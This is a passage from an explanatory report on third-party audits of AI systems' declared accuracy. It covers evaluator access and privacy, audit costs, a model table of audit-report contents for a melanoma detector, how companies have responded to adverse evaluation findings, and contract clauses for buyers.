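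Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluations useful now that major AI companies have promised evaluators access. The distinction between access and evidence also matters for declared accuracy, because an auditor might have full access to a model's weights for a month and still learn nothing about the declared figure if she has no fresh test cases. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly questions whether Anthropic's way of admitting outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

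The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, says that third parties can test whether a company's safety conclusions hold up under a different method. They can also supply extra staff or specialist knowledge, but this does less to check the company's claims. A buyer who reads that a third party "tested" a system should therefore find out which of these jobs it did.

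Trade secrets are a less serious obstacle to an ordinary accuracy check than to some other audits, because the check often needs only the answers that the provider already sells to its customers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need secrecy as much as model owners do, and that current arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly. The paper suggests cryptography and secure hardware as possible solutions.

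Some providers limit testing through their terms of service, as LexisNexis did by prohibiting automated queries. The Stanford HAI workshop report *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* calls for legal safe harbours to protect researchers who test in good faith.

Audit costs are hardest on small companies, because the number of test cases doesn't shrink with the size of the provider. If two employees each spend five minutes on each of 386 refund requests, the work takes about 64 hours, whether the provider has ten customers or 10,000. Desai, despite her interest in selling audits, warns that very expensive assurance would leave smaller firms out, and thinks requirements should match the risk. Testing several products together also lowers the cost for each company. The London retinal study used one set of human grades for all eight companies.

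### What an audit report has to contain

A reader can rely on an audit only if the report shows what the auditor did and what might have influenced the result. The following table lists what the report must include, with invented details for the melanoma detector.

| Contents | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | At least 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with all nine elements written out |
| The system | Version 2.1, threshold 0.30, hash of the weights, tested 2 to 6 November 2026 |
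| The auditor | Names, qualifications, and the laboratory's accreditation with its scope |
| Money and other ties | The provider chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee in advance. She has done no other work for it in three years |
| Other audits | One earlier audit, of version 2.0, which failed |
| Access | The auditor ran the system on her own computers, and the provider never saw the cases |
| The cases | How she drew them, how many she excluded and why |
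| The right answers | Laboratory examination or a year of follow-up, with the number of cases left unresolved |
| The results | 450 of 500 melanomas flagged (90%, interval 87.1% to 92.3%) and 475 of 500 harmless moles left unflagged (95%, interval 92.7% to 96.6%) |
| The plan | Where she registered it, and every departure from it |
| Limits | No children, and no photographs from the patients' own phones |
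| The provider's influence | It could correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but not change the findings. Its reply is attached |
| When the result lapses | With any new model or threshold, or after two years |

The auditor's conclusion has to match the test results. In this example she could write that she had shown a sensitivity above 87% and had found no evidence against the declared 90%. "Independently verified: 90% accurate" would be wrong because the test didn't establish 90% and because the figure measures sensitivity rather than overall accuracy.

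If several organisations contribute evidence, the reader needs to know who supplied what. A reporting checklist from CHAI (2024), an American coalition for health AI, records this in a table at the front. For each version of the document, the table lists the model version, the kind of evidence, the person responsible, the organisation and the date. One sample entry attributes evidence to the hospital and the development team, and another attributes evidence about how people use the system to an outside consultant.

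### After an unfavourable finding

Even a good audit report may change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluations of leading AI models that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The evaluations contained 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no public response from the company that was specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding. Among a larger group of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on policy, but only one led to binding action.

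These findings concern safety hazards. The true share of ignored findings could be well below 86%, because companies may have responded to some of them without saying so. But customers can't rely on repairs that companies haven't announced. The Belfer Center compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and verifying the repairs.

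A buyer can write such a procedure for a declared accuracy figure into the contract. A hospital could require the provider to correct its published figure within 30 days of a failed audit, tell every customer, and pay for a new test on fresh cases before restoring the old claim. The hospital could also keep the right to cancel without waiting for a regulator.
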